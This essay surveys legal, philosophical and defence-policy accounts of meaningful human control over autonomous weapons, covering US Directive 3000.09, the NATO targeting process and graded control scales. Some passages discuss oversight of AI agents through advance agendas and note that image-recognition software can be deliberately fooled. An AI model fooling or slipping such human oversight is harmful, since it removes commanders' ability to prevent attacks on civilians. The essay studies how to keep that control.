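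A weapon built on this rule might refuse an operator's order to fire on a vehicle near a hospital. Moyes's doubts about weapons that hold their fire for ambulances would apply here too. Worse, if an operator wanted to spare a lawful target out of mercy, the weapon would attack anyway, because sparing it would conflict with the commander's more distant plan. Boulanin and colleagues wanted to leave room for such mercy. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on the rule, and they mention that other policies could give users more freedom. They regard which reasons a system should track as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

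### Which reasons count?

Veluwenkamp found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A *motivating* reason is the reason for which someone acts. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. A commander who attacks a convoy believing it is carrying shells, when it is actually carrying refugees, has a motivating reason to attack but no normative one.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the account needs normative reasons, meaning good reasons. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why, for example, people with an irresistible addiction are not responsible for taking drugs. Such people act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe it will give them a high, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop. An account that is appealing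 because it builds on this theory should therefore be about good reasons too.

This would apparently change the verdict on the commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate drone. The drone responds to what motivates the commander, but not to the normative reasons against killing civilians, so tracking would fail. The new verdict better fits the requirement that a system respond to relevant *moral* reasons. But control would no longer be compatible with every purpose, and a dispute about whether a weapon is under control could turn into a dispute about whether the attack is right.

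Veluwenkamp then raises a problem about responsibility. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On these theories, the reason to spare a busload of civilians applies equally to the operator, the commander and the engineer. A drone that responds to this reason is responding to a reason they all share, so tracking cannot show that the commander in particular is responsible.

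Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject several popular moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and look for another justification. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to tracing, which Veluwenkamp prefers. This last option also seems best for weapons, because tracking would then concern whether the weapon behaves as it should, and tracing would concern who must answer for it.

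Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend the link between tracking and responsibility for AI agents in general. They argue that some reasons belong to a person because of that person's role. A supervisor, unlike a stranger, has reasons to make time for their students. IHL likewise assigns some duties by role. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to cases with a single person in charge, and an attack usually involves several people with overlapping roles.

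Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem, that reasons often fail to settle what to do. Suppose soldiers mutiny because nobody has paid them. Their commanding officer could negotiate with them or punish them, and there may be good reasons for both even if neither is the better choice. The two options need not be equally good, because justice and expedience can't be measured in a common unit. More information or computing power would not produce a single right answer.

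Kozlovski thinks neither of the proposals above solves this. Normative reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open. Ordering reasons by distance works only if somebody can rank them, and Kozlovski doubts that anyone could give each reason a precise value. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that their rule needs only an order, but an order does not help when the conflicting reasons are equally distant, as they are when the law on proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

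This matters for weapons because a proportionality judgement may allow more than one reasonable answer. A weapon can then track all the relevant reasons without those reasons determining which option it chooses. Designers could build in a method for choosing, but they would then have made part of the judgement themselves. Kozlovski mentions a suggestion that AI systems should give no recommendation in such cases, but objects that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

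### Control with nobody watching

On this account, a weapon with no operator can be under meaningful human control if the whole system tracks well and somebody meets the tracing condition. Anyone who agrees with Asaro that a person must decide shortly before each attack will see this as a reason to reject the account.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think such weapons were acceptable. They judged that robots could not follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt to a changing battlefield, and that a robot which started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. This judgment depends on the technology, so it may not last. Their more durable requirement is that a person must always understand the weapon and be answerable for it. A commander can meet this at launch, so their account permits some weapons that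 nobody watches. It does not address the objection that a machine should never decide whether a person dies, however well it responds to reasons.

Baum and colleagues explain how someone might keep control without watching. Their example is an AI assistant that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of the assistant, and reviewing the overall pattern later may be too late. The user therefore sets an agenda in advance, covering:

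- what the agent should pursue;
- what it may and may not do;
- which considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case;
- when it must hand the decision back to a person.

The user then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues describe this as a way to make the agent track distant reasons. They acknowledge the risk of an "illusion of control", in which agendas and inspection records become paperwork that changes nothing. If a high-risk system cannot meet their requirements, they want people to postpone using it.

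A commander's orders for an autonomous weapon could contain the same four kinds of instruction. But while the head of a research group discovers a gap in the agenda when an assistant declines the wrong meeting, a commander might discover a gap in the orders when the weapon strikes civilians. Armed forces would therefore have to find most of these gaps in tests and exercises.

### Responsible but powerless

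Read literally, the tracing condition requires someone to understand the weapon and their own responsibility, but not to be able to stop the weapon. The engineer who discovered the mud fault might meet the condition without having the authority to ground the drones. The words "in a position to understand" weaken the requirement further, because a commander who had the manual but never read it would qualify. The wording rightly stops people from escaping responsibility by staying ignorant, but merely having the manual does not help the commander control the drones.

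The danger is that armed forces will name someone as responsible and change nothing else. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine, typically the operator, takes the blame for failures of the wider system. Its example is an operator who approved a decision they had no means to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, contains a useful rule for avoiding this. If the people held responsible for an action lack the authority, information, tools or time to stop it, an organisation can move the responsibility to whoever already has them. It could also give the people it holds responsible what they lack.

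Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this objection in their text, though not in their definition. They write that tracing is not only about finding someone to blame, and that it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. Kozlovski reads them the same way. Arbitrarily naming a safety driver or a software engineer does not achieve tracing, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act. These requirements largely answer the objection, but anyone who turned the account into a rule would have to include them.

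Some harms will occur even if everyone has been careful. Baum and colleagues distinguish being *answerable*, which means owing others an explanation, from being to blame. They hold that people who delegate to an AI agent are answerable for any harm their role required them to guard against, even one they could not have foreseen, because they could have taken precautions earlier. They may be able to justify or excuse what happened. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, the company that supplied the system is answerable too. A commander could therefore owe an explanation for a strike without deserving punishment. This is fairer than insisting that someone must be to blame, but it does not increase the control anyone had before the strike.

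### How much is enough?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but do not claim that they are enough. They require a system to track the relevant reasons on a "sufficient" number of occasions, but they set no threshold and expect the required level to depend on the context. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go further and turn the conditions into criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees.

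A single figure for how well a weapon tracks would not be much use, because tracking depends on the surroundings. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian truck in a hundred for an army truck, and that its mistakes are independent. If five civilian trucks pass under it, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. If a hundred pass, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The same software might track well enough on a military road and badly on a public one. The calculation does not settle whether a commander should accept a 5% chance.

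The account also leaves open how much understanding is required. Kozlovski notes that it is deliberately vague about whether someone must understand a system's inner logic or only know how it usually behaves. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how the system's behaviour unfolds. If applied strictly to weapons, this view might exclude many drones that use machine learning. If knowing the usual behaviour is enough, thorough testing could qualify them.

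Researchers have started to measure control. Calvert describes a method for automated cars that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. Such a score could show that a drone's engineers understand it and its commanders do not. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reports that the existing literature contains no scored test with a threshold for comparing systems with each other and with a legal standard, and sets out to supply one for cyber operations by states. Somebody still has to choose the passing score, which depends on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Article 36 has not set one either, but the philosophers' account at least gives weapon reviewers two things to test: whether the weapon would have behaved differently if the vehicle had been a bus, and whether anyone who knows the answer also has the authority to ground the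 weapon.

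## How do military lawyers and defence analysts define human control?

Defence analysts have mostly begun with weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy, rather than with a theory of responsibility, as the philosophers did. They ask what control people have over these weapons and treat that as the standard for new ones.

### Starting from weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre wrote the best-known account of this kind, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre led the working group that drafted the US directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) in 2012, according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

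Horowitz and Scharre were partly replying to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate about the target, and a way to abort the attack quickly. They objected that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody could call back a thrown rock. They argued that a definition excluding such old weapons doesn't help identify what is new about autonomy, and that governments would refuse to adopt a definition that ruled out weapons they use without controversy, some of which make civilian casualties less likely.

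Defence analysts have examined how people use force now. A soldier entering a building may have a fraction of a second to decide whether someone is a combatant. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries had defences like the Phalanx, whose crews decide on the rules of engagement, switch the system on and watch it, but don't press a button for each target.

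Horowitz and Scharre contrasted these cases with a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing about the target or the consequences. From what the real cases have and this one lacks, they drew three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
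3. Design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

The first two components are meant to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible. The third deals mainly with safety, since a weapon that is lawful when it works could malfunction and strike one wrong target after another.

Horowitz and Scharre took the idea of "adequate" information from Article 36, but they disagree with the group about who must have it. Article 36 wants a single informed judgement that takes everything into account. Horowitz and Scharre would let one person choose the target and another release the weapon, each accountable for their own part. They add that relying on colleagues does not mean trusting them blindly.

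They left open whether meaningful human control adds a new legal requirement or only describes what it takes to comply with existing law. They also did not settle the level at which people must exercise it. A general who approves the rules of engagement for a whole campaign also makes an informed, conscious decision, and the three components do not rule this out as too remote. Moyes and Roff, by contrast, insisted on control at the tactical level.

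### Why homing missiles and defensive guns pass

An account built this way will accept most existing weapons. Horowitz and Scharre think a trained crew has effective control over a "fire and forget" missile, even though they cannot recall it after launch, because they know how it behaves and where it goes wrong, and can choose when to fire it.

The US Department of Defense directive sets a similar condition. It classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets the operator has selected. Suppose a ship fires at a warship over the horizon, and the missile's seeker switches on several minutes later. If the warship is alone, the crew knows what the missile will hit. If a ferry is crossing nearby, the crew may not know, and the second component fails. Whether a missile satisfies the account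 therefore depends on the circumstances of each use.

Defensive guns satisfy the components because the crew makes an informed decision when it switches the gun on, and can switch it off if, say, a friendly aircraft approaches. The crew does not have to make a separate decision about each incoming missile.

This method is flawed because it assumes that present practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre assert that people have sufficient information and effective control in all their examples, and that supervised defences have operated for decades without raising significant questions. Yet in a footnote they cite the 2003 shootdowns by the Patriot, a supervised defence, as a real case of the accountability gap they want to close. Patriot crews had not learned how unreliable the classification software was, so they lacked what the second and third components require. The list is therefore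 stricter than the practice it was derived from, and more useful than one would expect from its origins. Bode and Watts's worry that practice has quietly lowered the standard applies more to the method than to the list.

Long acceptance is also weak evidence by itself. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them. Horowitz and Scharre can reply that they started only from uncontroversial weapons, but a weapon may be uncontroversial because nobody has looked at it closely.

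### Control spread through the targeting process

One of Horowitz and Scharre's examples is a pilot who bombs a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders have already approved. The pilot did not choose the target and may know only what the aircraft's sensors show about it. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military technology and law, centred her argument on cases like this in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

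Ekelhof thought the debate wrongly pictured one person facing one weapon. Armed forces control the use of force through a targeting process that begins long before anyone launches anything. NATO doctrine divides it into six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, within limits that political leaders have laid down.
2. Intelligence staff and other specialists study possible targets. They check, with legal advice, that these are military objectives, and put them in order of priority.
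3. Planners compare the weapons available, and estimate what each would do to the target and to civilians nearby.
4. The commander decides which targets to attack and assigns forces to them.
5. The unit plans its mission and carries it out, checking as far as it can that the target is the right one and that nothing important has changed.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed into the next round of decisions.

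Before a pilot takes off to drop a satellite-guided bomb on a bunker, other people have chosen the bunker, the bomb and probably the exact point of impact, and have estimated the civilian harm. If there is cloud, the pilot may never see the bunker. The pilot alone therefore has little meaningful human control over the strike, although hardly anyone calls the bomb an autonomous weapon. Ekelhof concluded that control is distributed across the organisation, and that governments should ask how autonomy would change the whole process, not only the last step.

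The pilot's share is sometimes larger. When a target appears during a mission, the same steps may take only minutes and involve few people. Horowitz and Scharre note that the pilot may then have to decide personally, or a controller on the ground may take the main responsibility.

Ekelhof's argument is a good answer to the claim that the last operator must personally make every judgement, but it supports autonomous weapons less than it might seem to. The process works for the bunker because analysts, lawyers and planners all examined that bunker. If a Hornet searches a road and picks its own truck, they can examine the road, the usual traffic and the target profile beforehand, but not the truck, because nobody knows yet which one it will be. The software has therefore taken over part of the second phase as well as part of the fifth. Whether the earlier phases make up for this depends on how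 well knowledge of the road predicts what the drone will hit.

When many people share control, it may also turn out that none of them has it. For example, a pilot could attack a school because an analyst trusted an old report, a lawyer trusted the analyst's description, the commander trusted both and the pilot trusted the commander, even though each of them behaved reasonably. Ekelhof responds by treating control as something the organisation exercises, through a process that assigns each judgement to a role and puts a commander in charge of the decision to attack. On this view, people can share control without losing it, provided that people still make the important judgements somewhere in the process and that everyone knows where.

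An investigator can use this to decide whom to question about the school. But people can be assigned a role without having the necessary knowledge, as the Patriot crews found. The philosophers' tracing condition would expose that failure because it requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects. A targeting process could meet the condition by having someone check that the separate judgements are consistent and giving that person the authority to stop the attack.

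### Existing law as a floor

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof used the rules that already govern attacks to limit what "meaningful human control" could mean, but not to define it. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she pointed out that governments could all endorse the phrase and mean quite different things by it. One state might require an informed person to approve every action the weapon takes, another might be satisfied if an operator could watch and veto, and a third might regard the original programming as enough control.

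Longer definitions still leave room for disagreement. Crootof expected that if governments adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components, they would argue instead about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and proper training.

She saw some advantage in this vagueness. Governments can more easily agree on a general principle first and work out its content later, and a flexible rule can outlast the technology that prompted it. Weapons law already has such rules, including the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That ban settles the extreme cases and leaves room for reasonable disagreement about others. Campaigners argued that it already made anti-personnel mines unlawful. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful.

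The general rule was too vague to settle the argument over mines, and the states that wanted to ban them negotiated a separate treaty. A treaty that only required meaningful human control might likewise leave the argument over drones like the Hornet unsettled.

Crootof mainly proposed that existing IHL serve as an "interpretative floor". Governments could give "meaningful human control" whatever meaning they agreed on, as long as it did not weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. She gave the example of a commander who can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. The bomber might offer more human control, but the munition may be more accurate and endanger fewer civilians. Crootof would reject a definition that forced the commander to use the bomber, because it would increase control but reduce protection for civilians. She thought the robot arms control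 committee's 2014 standards would have this effect if they applied to every attack. They could also expose troops to needless danger, since a defensive system may have to react before anyone knows a missile is coming.

The floor excludes some definitions but leaves a wide range open. Moyes's requirement of a new human judgement for each attack would normally meet it, and so would a much weaker rule that repeated existing IHL. Crootof's final wording also goes further than her argument supports. She would reject any definition that prioritises control when doing so increases the risk to either soldiers or civilians. But the three rules she relies on mainly protect civilians, and none requires an attacker to reduce the risk to its own soldiers. A government could accept the floor for civilians and still ask its troops to take somewhat more risk to keep a person involved.

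Crootof also disputed the claim by Human Rights Watch and IHRC that requiring meaningful human control would close the accountability gap. She thought the gap would remain because international criminal law punishes wilful acts. If a well-informed operator launched a well-tested weapon that then did something unforeseen and terrible, nobody would have committed a crime. She proposed dealing with accountability through "war torts" instead, a system in which states would be liable for serious violations and victims would receive compensation.

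### Lawyers who would do without the phrase

Some lawyers do not want the phrase "meaningful human control" in the law. The report of the CCW's 2015 expert meeting, which Crootof cites, recorded the view that the phrase might be useful as policy but should not become a legal criterion, because that "could undermine existing targeting law by introducing ambiguity". The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote that the standard conflicts in some important respects with the basic structure of the law of armed conflict.

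Michael Schmitt, a retired US Air Force lawyer, and Jeffrey Thurnher, then a serving US Army lawyer, published *Out of the Loop* in 2013, before the phrase "meaningful human control" had spread. They argued that someone can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if nobody controls the particular engagement, because people decide how to program it and when to launch it. In 2014 Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli army's international law department, wrote with Anderson and Waxman that what matters is "ever greater compliance with the core obligations" of the law. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, argued in 2015 for regulating the effects of weapons rather than the weapons themselves.

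If these lawyers are right, a separate test of control adds little, because an attack that meets every rule of IHL should not become unlawful because a person had too small a part in it. Their position implies a definition that sets no separate minimum amount of control. Under it, human involvement is adequate when the people who plan, approve and launch an attack can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, given the weapon, the surroundings and the information reasonably available to them.

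This still requires a lot from a commander. A commander who released a drone over a road without checking whether buses used the road would have failed to take feasible precautions, whatever anyone called the failure. In most present cases, the result would be close to Horowitz and Scharre's second component.

The difference would grow as weapons improved, because a test of compliance would let the human role shrink further than the ICRC would accept. The test also leaves out Article 36's moral objection to weapons that target people, since such weapons may kill lawfully.

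Docherty's point that law often uses vague terms answers much of the charge of ambiguity, since IHL itself relies on "excessive" and "feasible". Military lawyers can fairly reply that they have manuals, training and decades of practice to help them apply those terms, and would have none for the new one. Their objection is stronger when human control conflicts with civilian protection, as in Crootof's bomber example. But Crootof's floor resolves that conflict while keeping the phrase "meaningful human control", so the objection applies only to definitions that would put control ahead of civilian protection.

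### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy makes similar assumptions, but Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control". The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". In a 2018 working paper for the GGE, the United States explained that no fixed level suits every context and that the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

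Judgement differs from direct control of a weapon, but it overlaps heavily with the ICRC's "control over effects", which may be why people mix the terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes how people use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, treats the American, British and NATO formulas as three policies based on the same body of law.

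The central phrase requires weapons to be designed to allow people to exercise judgement, but does not itself order anyone to exercise it in a particular attack. Other provisions fill some of this gap. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise such judgement, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

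Commanders therefore keep most of the decisions that Article 36 and the ICRC want a treaty to limit. The directive sets no maximum area or duration and does not require anyone to supervise the weapon after launch. It aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

Nor does it ban any type of weapon, as an article in Lawfare explains. It decides which ones need extra scrutiny. Two under secretaries of defence and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before forces receive them. Among other things, they have to verify that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement. Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

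- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging objects, not people, in sudden or massed attacks;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

The Phalanx comes under the second exemption when it shoots down missiles. A new drone that searched a road for army trucks would normally need the review, because a general class of target does not count as one that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks does count, so a drone that could attack only tanks from a formation its operator had selected would be semi-autonomous. It would not need the review, even if its software chose which tank to hit first. If the drone also had an autonomous mode, it would need approval.

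The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the design rule, so a weapon that skipped the review would still formally have to allow appropriate human judgement, but fewer senior people would have checked that it did.

Even people inside the Pentagon have misread the directive. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that outside advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

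### Has the directive changed?

The January 2023 text of the directive is the latest public version, but its future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. The directive seems to have stayed in force, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it in June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described its human judgement requirement as already established.

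The presidential order of 5 June gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September. The Department of Defense now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, though it could have finished one.

The order calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". If the new directive applied this definition strictly during an attack, it would require more than the current one does, because a crew can't correct a missile it has no contact with. It would require much less if correcting the software before the next mission were enough.

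The order also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. It argues that the update should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This is close to Ekelhof's point. Software that ranks targets for a headquarters may shape an attack more than the drone that carries it out, but the current directive is mainly about the drone.

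A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the standard into law, where the department could not revise it alone. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive's central rule only requires a design that allows them to. The bill would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out, it does not say what the judgement would consist of. A court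 or an inspector would therefore have little to measure compliance against.

Rules more specific than this do not always change what engineers build. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, including that relevant staff understand the technology and can switch off a system that misbehaves. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that officials said the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects the watchdog surveyed included software for recognising targets.

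## Should the required control vary with the weapon and the situation?

Someone can agree with the United States that the right level of human judgement depends on the context and still want rules for how it varies, because without them a government can call almost any level appropriate.

Other proposals apply one standard to every weapon. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar, wrote in 2016 that a person must always decide in real time whether to kill and whether each attack is legal. The operator must also authorise the attack, monitor the weapon and be able to abort. The Dutch government favoured a much looser standard, the "wider loop", under which the control commanders exercise when planning an attack is enough.

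Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue against applying either a strict or a loose rule to all weapons. They say a strict rule could ban defences such as the Phalanx, whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes, while a loose rule would let a drone choose its own targets in areas with civilians for hours after launch. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time, the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital.

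The same function can also need different control in different places. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers, gave the example of an automatic counterattack, in which a system fires at the source of enemy fire. Before it fires, someone has to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement, which may differ for another use of the same function.

### Sharkey's five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini built their model on a scale by Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it from research on how people supervise machines:

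1. A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks one target, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
4. Software picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.
5. Software picks a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal, would accept level 2 if the person really deliberates about the options, and rejects levels 3, 4 and 5. Even at level 2, a ranked list is risky because a hurried operator may take the top entry.

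The reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one. When they reason fast, they ignore doubt and invent explanations, so an observer who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. They also overlook missing evidence, and may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention.

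At level 3, Sharkey fears that the operator will accept the computer's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence. In an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, operators used an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Those who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. The West Point cadets coped better with bad advice, but they had judged the aircraft for themselves before the advice arrived. A person at level 3 sees the machine's choice first, so the cadets' results do not refute Sharkey.

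Level 4 adds time pressure and lets the attack proceed if the operator does nothing, whereas at level 3 it would not proceed. Sharkey thinks level 4 therefore undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt.

Sharkey's scale has five levels, but the minimum is the same for every weapon. A Phalanx in automatic mode operates at level 4 at best, and the guidelines make no exception for defensive guns. They also require "full contextual and situational awareness", which Horowitz and Scharre had already criticised as a standard soldiers have never met. A Hornet could meet the minimum or fall short of it, depending on its settings. It operates at level 2 when an operator picks from the vehicles it has detected, and at level 5 when it picks one itself and nobody is watching.

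### What the human is there to do

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, also belong to Sharkey's committee. They kept the five levels but let the required level vary. They first asked what a person contributes to an attack, and identified three roles.

A person serves as a fail-safe by stopping a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. This can work even if people make as many mistakes as machines, as long as they make different ones. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make errors that anyone watching would have caught.

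A person also has to be accountable. A commander who releases a complex weapon into a confused battle can plausibly claim not to have known what it would do, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want control strict enough to rule out that excuse. They reject Crootof's view that payments by the state could make up for missing criminal responsibility, because payments repair damage but don't declare that a person did wrong, as a conviction does.

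The remaining role is moral agent. A person should make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, out of respect for the dignity of everyone affected, including enemy soldiers. Amoroso and Tamburrini require the human to fill all three roles in every use of a weapon, but how much involvement this takes varies.

### From conditions to a level

Principles this general do not tell a ship's captain what to do, so Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "bridge rules" of the form "if these conditions hold, then this level of control is required". The conditions fall into three groups:

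- **What** the weapon is for: whether it attacks or defends, whether planners knew the target in advance or the weapon finds it during the mission, and whether there are people in the target.
- **Where** it operates: whether civilians or friendly forces are present, how quickly the situation changes, and whether it will meet hostile autonomous systems.
- **How** it works: whether it loiters, relies on learned behaviour or operates in a swarm.

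The required level of control comes from Sharkey's scale, with small changes. At level 4 of the revised scale, a supervisor can override the weapon's choices and abort the attack. Unlike Sharkey's definition, this one does not mention limited time. That makes level 4 easier to accept on paper, but a Phalanx crew still has just as little time to intervene.

Where no rule applies, the weapon must operate at level 1 or 2. Only an international agreement can create an exception, and states must agree that the lower level still lets a person fill all three roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare this default to the precautionary principle in environmental law. They also suggest which exceptions states might consider:

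| Conditions | Lowest level |
| --- | --- |
| The weapon only defends, and only against objects | 4 |
| People selected the target during planning | 3 |
| The target is a person or has people inside, but the surroundings are fully structured and free of civilians, as in some deserts or on the high seas | 3 |
| Anything else | 1 or 2 |

They rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so tightly limited that every targeting decision can be traced to a human operator. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming are all reasons to prefer levels 1 and 2.

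A commander might want to use a Hornet drone to attack army trucks on a supply road. The trucks have drivers, and civilians use the road too. The drone loiters, its vehicle recognition may rely on machine learning, and nobody knows at launch which truck it will find.

The default applies because none of the exceptions fits. The drone is not defending anything, planners have not selected a particular truck, and a public road is not a structured environment. An operator must therefore either find the truck or choose it from several that the software has detected. Letting the drone propose one truck for approval would not be enough, however well it had performed in tests.

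If the road crossed a desert where no civilians lived or travelled, states might have agreed to an exception at level 3. But the drone would still loiter, which favours a higher level. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't say how to weigh these two considerations, so the states writing the rule would have to decide.

Homing missiles are another difficult case. A missile that locks on to a target the operator has picked is at level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini also assign level 1 when an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do so because the operator has defined the mission so precisely, though the case looks like level 5. The US directive likewise accepts a particular formation of tanks as a target that a person has selected.

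They would not make an exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked, although they call this a borderline case. They point out that the Royal Air Force found an early version, which could only work autonomously, incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force asked for a modification that let people pick targets with a laser. It evidently wanted tighter control in that campaign, but this does not show that the autonomous mode would be wrong against ships in open water. The missile examples also show that a weapon's level depends on how precisely someone has described the target, and lawyers may disagree about how precise that description must be.

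### Kwik's sequence of decisions

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has the commander go through the same steps with every weapon. The results, rather than a level assigned to the weapon, determine how tightly to restrict it. Kwik drew the steps from official statements, policy papers and academic work published between 2013 and 2021.

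The central figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon. Other people supply much of what the Deployer needs:

| Element | What it involves | Who supplies it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | Understanding the weapon, the surroundings and how they will affect each other | The Deployer, with help from designers, trainers and intelligence staff | Before choosing a weapon |
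| Weaponeering | Deciding whether to use this weapon at all | The Deployer | Once informed |
| Context control | Limiting targets, munitions, area and time, and possibly supervising the weapon | The Deployer sets limits that the design allows; an operator supervises | Before launch, and during the mission if there is a live link |
| Prediction | Foreseeing what the weapon is likely to do | The Deployer, using awareness and context control | Before launch |
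| Accountability | Answering for a violation | Mainly the Deployer | Afterwards |

Prediction and accountability result from the other elements, so the Deployer cannot simply add them at the end. After the mission, the staff assess what happened and use that assessment in the next decision.

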